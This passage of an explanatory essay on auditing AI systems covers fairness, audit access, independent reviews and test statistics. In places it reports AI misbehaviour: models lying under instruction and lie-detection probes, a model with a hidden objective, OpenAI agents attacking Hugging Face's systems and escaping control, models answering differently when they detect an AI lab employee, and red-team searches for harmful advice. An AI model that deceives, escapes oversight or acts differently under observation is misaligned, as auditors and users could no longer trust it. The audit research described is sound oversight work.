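Unlike the other error rates, the 6% in the last row applies only to the 500 questions tested, because nobody knows how closely they resemble what customers ask. But the auditor can prove equally well in all three uses that a failure exists.

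### The argument that no general-purpose model can be fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, a 2024 paper on large language models, Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue that better tests would not solve the problem for fairness. They examine the definitions of fairness that researchers developed for narrower systems, such as credit models, and conclude that each either does not extend to a general-purpose model or is infeasible in practice.

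The simplest definition of fairness is unawareness, which requires that a system not receive the sensitive attribute. A lender can delete the column for sex, but language models can often guess a writer's age, sex and location from the many clues in text. Removing those clues may also ruin the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time in South America, which no longer explains why she had an easy time if Portugal is removed.

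A related definition, fair representations, requires that the system's internal description of a person contain no trace of the sensitive attribute. But an attribute that one use should exclude may be needed in another. A lender may want to exclude sex, but a model helping someone write an email about how a manager treats women has to take it into account. Medical advice may depend on whether the patient is pregnant. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some use would make the model much less useful for all of them.

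Whether a system meets a group definition of fairness, such as equal approval rates, depends on the population. Suppose a system approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. In one town, 60% of people in each of two groups earn that much, so the approval rates are equal. In another town, the shares are 60% and 40%, so the same rule gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on.

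Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar results, so someone has to define "similar". Comparing income and debts might be enough for a loan decision but not for a medical question. Counterfactual fairness is hard to test. Changing the name on a woman's file does not account for the different career and income she might have had if she had been born male.

Anthis and colleagues also note that fairness does not compose, meaning that two fair models can make an unfair system. Suppose one model shortens loan files by leaving out income from second jobs, and another scores the shortened files by income. Each model applies the same rule to everyone, but together they penalise whichever group more often has a second job.

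Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not mathematical, and some parts are stronger than others. The point about populations is close to arithmetic, but it also applies to credit models, and lenders deal with it by testing on their own applicants. The objection to fair representations is weaker, because a model can understand sex and still ignore it when scoring a loan. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to be fair in any context. The failure of unawareness matters less to an auditor who measures results. Upstart's auditors could have calculated its approval ratios in the same way if the model had known every applicant's race.

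The best response is to audit particular uses instead of certifying a model as fair, as Anthis and colleagues also recommend. The bank's scoring tool has known applicants and a clear decision, so an auditor can choose a definition of fairness and test it. But ten uses, five groups and four countries make 200 combinations, before counting people who belong to more than one group. Auditors have to choose which to test, and harms in the rest go unmeasured. Anthis and colleagues want companies to share information about real use, which would help auditors choose. They also suggest using AI to write and grade tests at a larger scale, but warn that these tools have their own biases.

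### Auditing the company, the model and the application

Fairness depends heavily on how a model is used, but Mökander and colleagues argue for auditing more than applications because some problems, such as poor choices of training data, are easier to deal with upstream. Their governance, model and application audits support different claims and require different kinds of access.

A governance audit mainly supports claims about the provider's processes and requires the most access, including to internal documents, staff and training records. A model audit tests properties that are likely to carry over to many products, such as how the model handles unusual inputs and whether an attacker can extract personal data from it. Auditors need the model and its training data for these tests. *Auditing large language models* argues that model audits are poorly suited to judging discrimination, because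 what counts as unjust varies with the use and the jurisdiction.

An application audit checks whether a product's purpose is lawful and within the uses the provider intended, then examines the product's effects on people. Black-box access is often enough for this. The findings of governance, model and application audits are meant to inform each other. For example, if a model audit finds that the model misreads tables, the application audit of a bank that uses the model should check whether the bank has allowed for this. The bank's logs should help the provider improve the model, and the governance audit should check that the provider has a way to use them.

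The three types of audit still don't cover everything. The scheme includes no process audit of the deployer, because so many scattered organisations build on each model that such audits would be hard to carry out. In the loan example, the bank writes the instructions and decides which staff review the output, but nobody audits how it makes those decisions. Mökander and colleagues also recommend application audits only for selected products, so many products would never have one.

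A system can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues propose auditing any change that gives a system more ways to affect the world, such as internet access or a wider release. They are concerned with catastrophic risks, but the idea applies to the bank too. If the bank let its public adviser submit loan applications, a wrong answer could leave a customer in debt.

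Even when every layer has been audited, combining the results may be unsound. Reynolds argues that two well-supported findings do not automatically support a conclusion that combines them. Suppose a model audit finds that the model answers 95% of questions about lending law correctly, and a separate study finds that the bank's reviewers catch 90% of errors in draft letters. These findings do not establish that only 0.5% of letters (10% of 5%) would contain a legal error after review. The study may have tested the reviewers on wrong figures, whereas the model's mistakes may be plausible misreadings of the law. If reviewers catch only 20% of those, the rate is 4%. Even that figure assumes that the model makes errors in letters as often as it does on the audit's questions.

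Reynolds recommends checking whether the findings match in the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever they differ, the auditor needs further evidence to connect them. It also helps if the model's auditor publishes results for each type of question, because a model that averages 95% could score much lower on the one topic that matters to the bank. The auditor may do better to check a random sample of the letters the bank sent instead of connecting separate findings. This measures the final error rate directly, although it does not show whether the bank should change the model or retrain its reviewers.

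## Getting access and keeping independence

An auditor can check a random sample of the bank's letters only if the bank hands them over. Companies hold most of the evidence an audit needs and have reasons to withhold it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, mention trade secrets and privacy. They also note that people have extracted training data from models, and trained other models to imitate them, using only the models' answers to requests. An auditor who needs a company's permission also has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, so the terms of access affect the auditor's independence as well as the evidence.

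### What an auditor can ask for

The claim determines what to ask for. In an audit of the loan assistant, each kind of evidence could answer a different question:

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Bank and provider | How often the assistant recommends a refusal |
| Token probabilities | Provider | How close a particular recommendation was |
| Internal activity | Provider | Whether the model has worked out an applicant's sex from the file |
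| Weights | Provider | How a fixed copy behaves, including after retraining |
| Training data | Provider | Whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Logs | Bank and provider | What customers really ask, and which failures have already happened |
| Documents | Bank and provider | What each company tested before release, and what it found |
| Staff interviews | Bank and provider | Why someone accepted a known problem |

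The bank can share its own logs, documents and staff, but only the provider can share the model's weights or internal activity. The auditor may therefore need a separate agreement with each.

Deeper access does not always give a clearer answer. An auditor who can work out an applicant's sex from the model's internal activity knows that the model has that information, but not whether the model uses it to decide. Deeper access can still uncover things that outputs do not show. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send requests did not.

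To check claims about a company's process, auditors depend on documents and interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers interviews more important. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo argues that auditors can do no more with a million documents than with none, but staff can point them to the few that matter.

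### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from more access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks with varying amounts of each resource, and measured computing power by the probe's size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the probabilities or raw score behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. If two combinations of resources work equally well, an auditor who can't get one may be able to negotiate for the other.

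The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, meaning the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An error of 0.10 would turn a true gap of 15 percentage points into a reported gap of 5 or 25. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

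The second task was to detect falsified responses. Suppose an auditor submits an application that the model refuses, and the company instead reports the model's approval of a similar application. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

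Probes with access only to the predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. On average, adding access to the raw score behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the one nearest the input by 0.05. Probes with full access therefore averaged roughly 0.7, although those with the most resources did better. Increasing the number of queries beyond about 100 per model helped little.

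An auditor who suspects a company of falsifying its model's answers needs further evidence, such as the model's internal activity. A dishonest company could falsify that too, but Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activity are harder to fake than a single answer. Auditors who run their own copy of the model don't have to rely on the responses the company reports, but they still have to confirm that the copy matches the model in use.

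These first two tasks used small classifiers with only five inputs each, trained on synthetic data. There were 1,650 for the fairness gap and 1,500 for falsified responses. The exact results probably won't carry over to a language model, but the reasons behind them are more likely to, since a fairness gap is a property of outputs in any model.

The third task, lie detection, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer under those instructions about a statement it judged correctly without them. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

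Access to hidden layers mattered most, but one layer provided most of the benefit. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly less than the 0.92 they scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. A provider that refuses to release its weights might still agree to share the activity of one layer. However, one of the four models, Mistral, kept benefiting from deeper layers, so a rule based on the other three would have given its auditor too little access.

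With all the layers and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model denies knowing something after the user states a harmful purpose. In another, a model under similar pressure changes its usual answer. Scores on this second kind fell to 0.49 and 0.47 for two models, about the same as guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made performance on new kinds slightly worse. A plausible reason is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for some other reason.

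The difference between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.67 is large in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for lies and honest replies. With the threshold set midway between the two curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95 lies and wrongly flag about 500 honest replies, while one with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 62 and wrongly flag about 3,800. Even the better detector would produce about five false alarms for every lie it caught, so an auditor would have to check the flagged replies by other means.

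Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a minimum because other methods might achieve more with the same resources. They did not test access to weights, training data, logs or documents.

### The terms of two outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed two leading providers. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing and duration of the Anthropic review.

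| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Three people, six days on site | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour | The pace of AI progress at Anthropic and AI's part in it |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
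| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information |

At OpenAI, the investigators could examine only events from June 26 to July 13, although related activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards. The company's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary with the same title that the effectiveness of safeguards was also out of scope. The report therefore can't support a claim that OpenAI responded well or would prevent a similar incident.

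The review team's first visit to OpenAI lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and noted that the data was incomplete. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that their understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they received a much fuller dataset. If the review had ended as planned, the team would have published conclusions based on a misleading selection of data. Auditors who receive transcripts or logs should ask how the company chose them and, where possible, draw a separate random sample.

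Jackson and Ford also report that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Jackson and Ford's main criticism is that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions. Any auditor who depends on voluntary invitations faces the same pressure, but few say so in their reports.

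The Anthropic review had more time and broader access, but readers can check less of it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its general conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

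The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones and reach conclusions that an outsider with black-box access could not have reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was technically consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

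### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic adopted the proposal immediately. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also welcomed it.

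The argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that outsiders otherwise see only what it decides to publish. Anthropic releases hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may not be complete. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can at least say whether it supports the company's conclusions. By October, six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

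Working on the company's equipment may also reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed in a security update that in March 2026 attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May they had tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a provider could reasonably cite such incidents when refusing to let its weights leave its own systems.

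The main objection is that embedded evaluators will come to see things as the company does. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the two organisations are already too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence rules for accountants. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

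Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. I think this is the stronger of the two objections.

A company can end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement with an auditor who writes a critical report, but a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor for doing so.

Capture also does more damage when the evidence is secret. If the company redacts the data, readers can't judge for themselves whether the auditor's conclusions are too generous. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which one of the OpenAI investigators wrote in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about whether an AI system might try to escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that standards can develop.

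Embedded evaluators can't replace outside testers. Goyal and colleagues describe a range from a few insiders with deep access to many outsiders with more independence and less access. Outsiders also see the product as customers do. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they identified the user as an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator should still run some tests from an ordinary customer account.

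### Who pays and who may publish

METR takes no payment from the companies for these reviews, but it accepts free use of their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided access and free use. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's data, offices and free computing power arguably depends on it operationally.

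Upstart, by contrast, paid its auditor, but under an agreement that neither the fee nor the appointment would depend on the findings. That probably protected the auditor better than refusing payment would have, because Upstart could not easily end the audit if it disliked the results. A bank that commissions an audit of its loan assistant could offer the same terms, with a budget fixed in advance. The bank would also need the provider to agree not to cut off access during the audit.

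Publication rights are harder to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

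Under Amodei's proposal, as Krywko describes it, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact anything security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. In the November review, Anthropic left METR's general conclusions intact, but the review suggests that "proprietary" covers so much that Anthropic could still remove most of the best evidence for them.

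An auditor can limit the damage from redactions by agreeing before starting that the report will include the conclusions, mark every redaction, and indicate whether any conclusion depends on redacted material. The auditor can also assess the redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it compared the public and private versions and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers learn more from such a review than from the redactions alone, though they still have to trust the reviewer.

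### Testing without an invitation

Some auditors test systems without asking for permission. The Upstart audit grew out of a report that Upstart had not commissioned, and anyone with an account can send questions to a public chatbot. The company has no contractual right to edit the results of such a test, and it is less able to prepare special answers for a tester it can't identify. But the tester usually has only black-box access and has to pay for every query.

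The tester may also be breaking the company's terms of service. A safety test often involves asking for something harmful to see whether the model refuses. This can look like misuse to the provider, which might close the account halfway through the test or threaten to sue. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others for a "safe harbor", in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith.

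Such a promise would protect a tester only from the company that made it. Testing the bank's public adviser involves the bank's service as well as the provider's model, so the bank could still close the tester's account or sue. An uninvited tester should read both companies' terms before starting, and should save each result immediately in case the account closes before the test is finished.

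## Choosing test cases and calculating how many are needed

Once auditors have access to a system, by agreement or through an ordinary customer account, they have to decide what to send it. Upstart's auditors could use real loan applications, but auditors of a public chatbot have to build their own test cases.

### Stating what the cases represent

The auditor first states the test distribution, the population of inputs from which the audit draws its cases. For the bank's public adviser, this might be the questions about personal loans that customers typed in English during March. "Questions about money" would be too vague, because two people might disagree about which questions belong.

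Without a test distribution, a score describes only the questions the auditor asked. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy", which ExecutiveGov describes as performance across a broader population of similar questions. Suppose the adviser answers 470 of 500 questions correctly (94%). Its accuracy across the broader population is probably between 92% and 96%, but this estimate holds only if the auditor drew the 500 questions at random from that population.

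The test also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A test called "responsible lending" in which the assistant has to define an interest rate mostly measures vocabulary, and adding more such questions would not help.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

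Some of these weaknesses are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues point out that exams banning calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that passes may still fail on larger numbers. Counting refusals can also mislead as a measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biological research requests and found that ranking models by refusal rate can give a different order from ranking them by how well they tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. An auditor can detect this difference by including harmless requests that look dangerous.

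### Drawing the cases

The simplest method is to draw cases at random from the test distribution, but only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew any of their questions this way. An auditor can also draw extra cases of a rare type and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 5% of the bank's applications are handwritten. The auditor tests 300 typed and 300 handwritten files, and finds errors in 1% of the summaries of typed files and 10% of the summaries of handwritten ones. The unweighted average is 5.5%, but weighting each type by its real share gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.5%.

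Logs of real use are the best source for estimating how often something happens. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts after release. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 12 times, compared with 7 times for a test built from prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

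The forecasts of the rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One failure, in which the model pointlessly used its search tool as a calculator, was 21 times as common as forecast. Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service rather than from out-of-date conversations. An auditor who gets the bank's logs therefore also needs to reproduce the bank's tools and settings. The sample excluded business accounts and requests from other companies' software, so its rates would not apply to the bank's assistant.

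An outsider without access to private logs can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Its forecasts for three recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average. They were far worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Both studies used the same model to grade responses before and after release, so a close match between the forecast and observed rates does not prove that either is correct.

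Experts can write test cases for serious failures that rarely appear in the logs. For example, a lending lawyer can write a file in which the right recommendation depends on one clause, and record the correct answer in advance. But the failure rate on 200 such files is a poor estimate of the rate customers experience, because they may almost never send such a file.

Models can write thousands of cases cheaply, but someone has to check that the cases are realistic and the reference answers correct. Generated and fixed questions can also rank models differently. In one comparison in *SSP-Bench* (2026), the two kinds put 82% of pairs of models in the same order, but one model moved seven places in a ranking of 20. Reporting results separately for cases from logs, experts and models is safest, because a combined average doesn't describe a clear population.

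### Varying the wording

Customers ask the same question in many ways, and recent studies seem to disagree about how much the wording matters. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded questions on school-level maths, harder maths and general knowledge without changing the correct answers, then gave them to eight fairly small open models. One model, Phi-4, scored 93.4% on the original school-level maths questions. It answered at least one version correctly for 99.2% of those questions, but every version correctly for only 38.2%. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all the models and tests.

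That figure exaggerates the effect of any one rewording. There were about 20 rewordings per question, and a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would get the original and all 20 rewordings right only 34% of the time. Individual changes had smaller but still substantial effects. Adding blank space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Other models checked the rewordings and graded the answers without human validation, so some apparent failures may be mistakes by those models.

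Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to changes in instructions comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under an automatic scoring rule. When another model judged whether the answers had the same meaning as the correct one, the standard deviation across versions fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Ku (2026) found in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that switching between three sets of instructions changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two percentage points on 1,037 law-school admission questions.

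These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hua and colleagues, like Ku, changed the instructions around each question, whereas Thakur and colleagues changed the question itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also scored between 97% and 99% in Ku's test, which left little room for variation. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, all 12 versions gave the same result for only 73% of questions.

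The bank's instructions to its public adviser are fixed, but customers' wording varies, so the auditor should mainly vary the wording of the questions. One or two rewordings aren't enough. In Thakur and colleagues' data, testing with a single rewording identified 30% of the questions whose result changed under at least one rewording, while testing with ten identified 93%.

### Repeating each case

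Because a model samples its answers, testing one answer per question can miss failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most probable answer, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. A user who asks once would rarely see these failures, but a service with millions of users will produce some of them.

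How many times an auditor should repeat each question depends on the claim being tested. To estimate an error rate across customers, an auditor should usually use extra calls for new questions, because a second answer to the same question adds less information. Repeating a question is more useful for testing a claim about a particular case, such as whether the same application can lead to both an approval and a refusal. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, calculates that five repeats give less than a 25% chance of detecting even a large difference on a single question, and that an 80% chance requires 15 to 25 repeats.

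### Grading the answers

The auditor then needs a grader, which is often another model because people are too slow to read thousands of answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its own and five other models' replies to 400 harmful requests, with 12 versions of the grading instructions that all contained the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels and so could not tell which version was most accurate. An auditor should settle the grading instructions before seeing any results, publish them, and check the grades against human judgement.

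The human check also lets the auditor correct the reported rate. Suppose 2% of the assistant's outputs are failures, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of good outputs. It reports

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.03 = 0.0474$$

or 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. As with the lie detectors described earlier, most of the flags are false alarms. To recover the true rate, the auditor applies a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives in this form:

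$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.0474 - 0.03}{0.90 - 0.03} = 0.02$$

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's errors. If people check 200 good outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged six, the false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The corrected failure rate would be 4.2% at the low end of that range and below zero at the high end. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because only three examples of one kind had human labels.

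The auditor should therefore include the uncertainty about the grader in the final range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by randomly redrawing both the cases and the grader's error rates 10,000 times and applying the correction each time. The human-labelled outputs must also come from the system under test or a very similar one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a grader's error rates for another model assumes the grader judges both models equally well.

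When failures are rare, people can check every flagged output instead. In the example, 10,000 outputs would produce 474 flags, of which 180 would be real failures. Checking the flags would remove the false alarms but would not find the 20 failures the grader missed, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the loan assistant approves two groups at different rates. If the true rates are 80% and 77%, a small sample will often show no clear gap. The chance of detecting a gap that really exists is called the test's power, and auditors commonly aim for 80%. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

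$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.80 - 0.77)^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. A gap between 80% and 70% would take only about 290 cases per group. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation.

Testing both sides of a comparison on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because differences in difficulty between cases then cancel out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 969 shared questions are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models. For right-or-wrong answers, this holds if the models get different results on about 11% of the questions. If they differed more often, the auditor would need more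 questions.

The same work shows that making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Its simulation compared four equally good models in all six possible pairs and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. An auditor who compares many groups should use a stricter threshold for each comparison and report every comparison made.

These calculations assume independent cases, but repeated or similar cases often produce similar answers. Suppose an auditor makes 5,400 calls using 36 applicants' names, with 150 calls for each name. If answers for the same name have a correlation of 0.02, the design effect, a standard formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, is

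$$1 + (150 - 1) \times 0.02 = 3.98$$

Dividing 5,400 by 3.98 shows that the calls carry as much information as about 1,360 independent ones. That is roughly 680 per group if half the names belong to each, which is enough to detect a gap of about six percentage points but not three. Adding names helps much more than adding calls:

| Names | Calls per name | Total calls | Equivalent independent calls |
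|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 150 | 5,400 | 1,360 |
| 36 | 1,500 | 54,000 | 1,740 |
| 180 | 30 | 5,400 | 3,420 |

With 36 names and this correlation, the calls are equivalent to at most 1,800 independent ones, however many the auditor makes. The correlation may also be higher. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, measured a correlation of 0.066 between results for the same item and calculated that its 8,387 observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. The auditor can estimate the correlation from a small trial run before choosing the sample size. *GYROval* also warns that standard corrections for clustered data understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, so results from 36 names would need extra caution.

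### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are serious enough that even a very low rate matters. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence bound. In general, the bound after $n$ trials with no failures is about $3/n$, so bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in those 300,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000.

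This calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught about a fifth of known types of defect. If a grader caught a fifth of failures, the bound after 1,000 trials with no detected failures would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

Because random sampling finds rare failures so slowly, testers usually search for them. A person or another model sends a request, checks how close the answer came to a failure, and rewrites the request to get closer. Suppose 40 of the last 100 requests in such a search make the public adviser suggest hiding a debt. The 40% measures how well the search worked, not how often customers send such requests. An auditor can use a search to discover a kind of failure and then measure its rate on a fresh random sample of ordinary requests. The query-saving method of Hartmann and colleagues aims to estimate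 a fairness gap accurately rather than to find failures.

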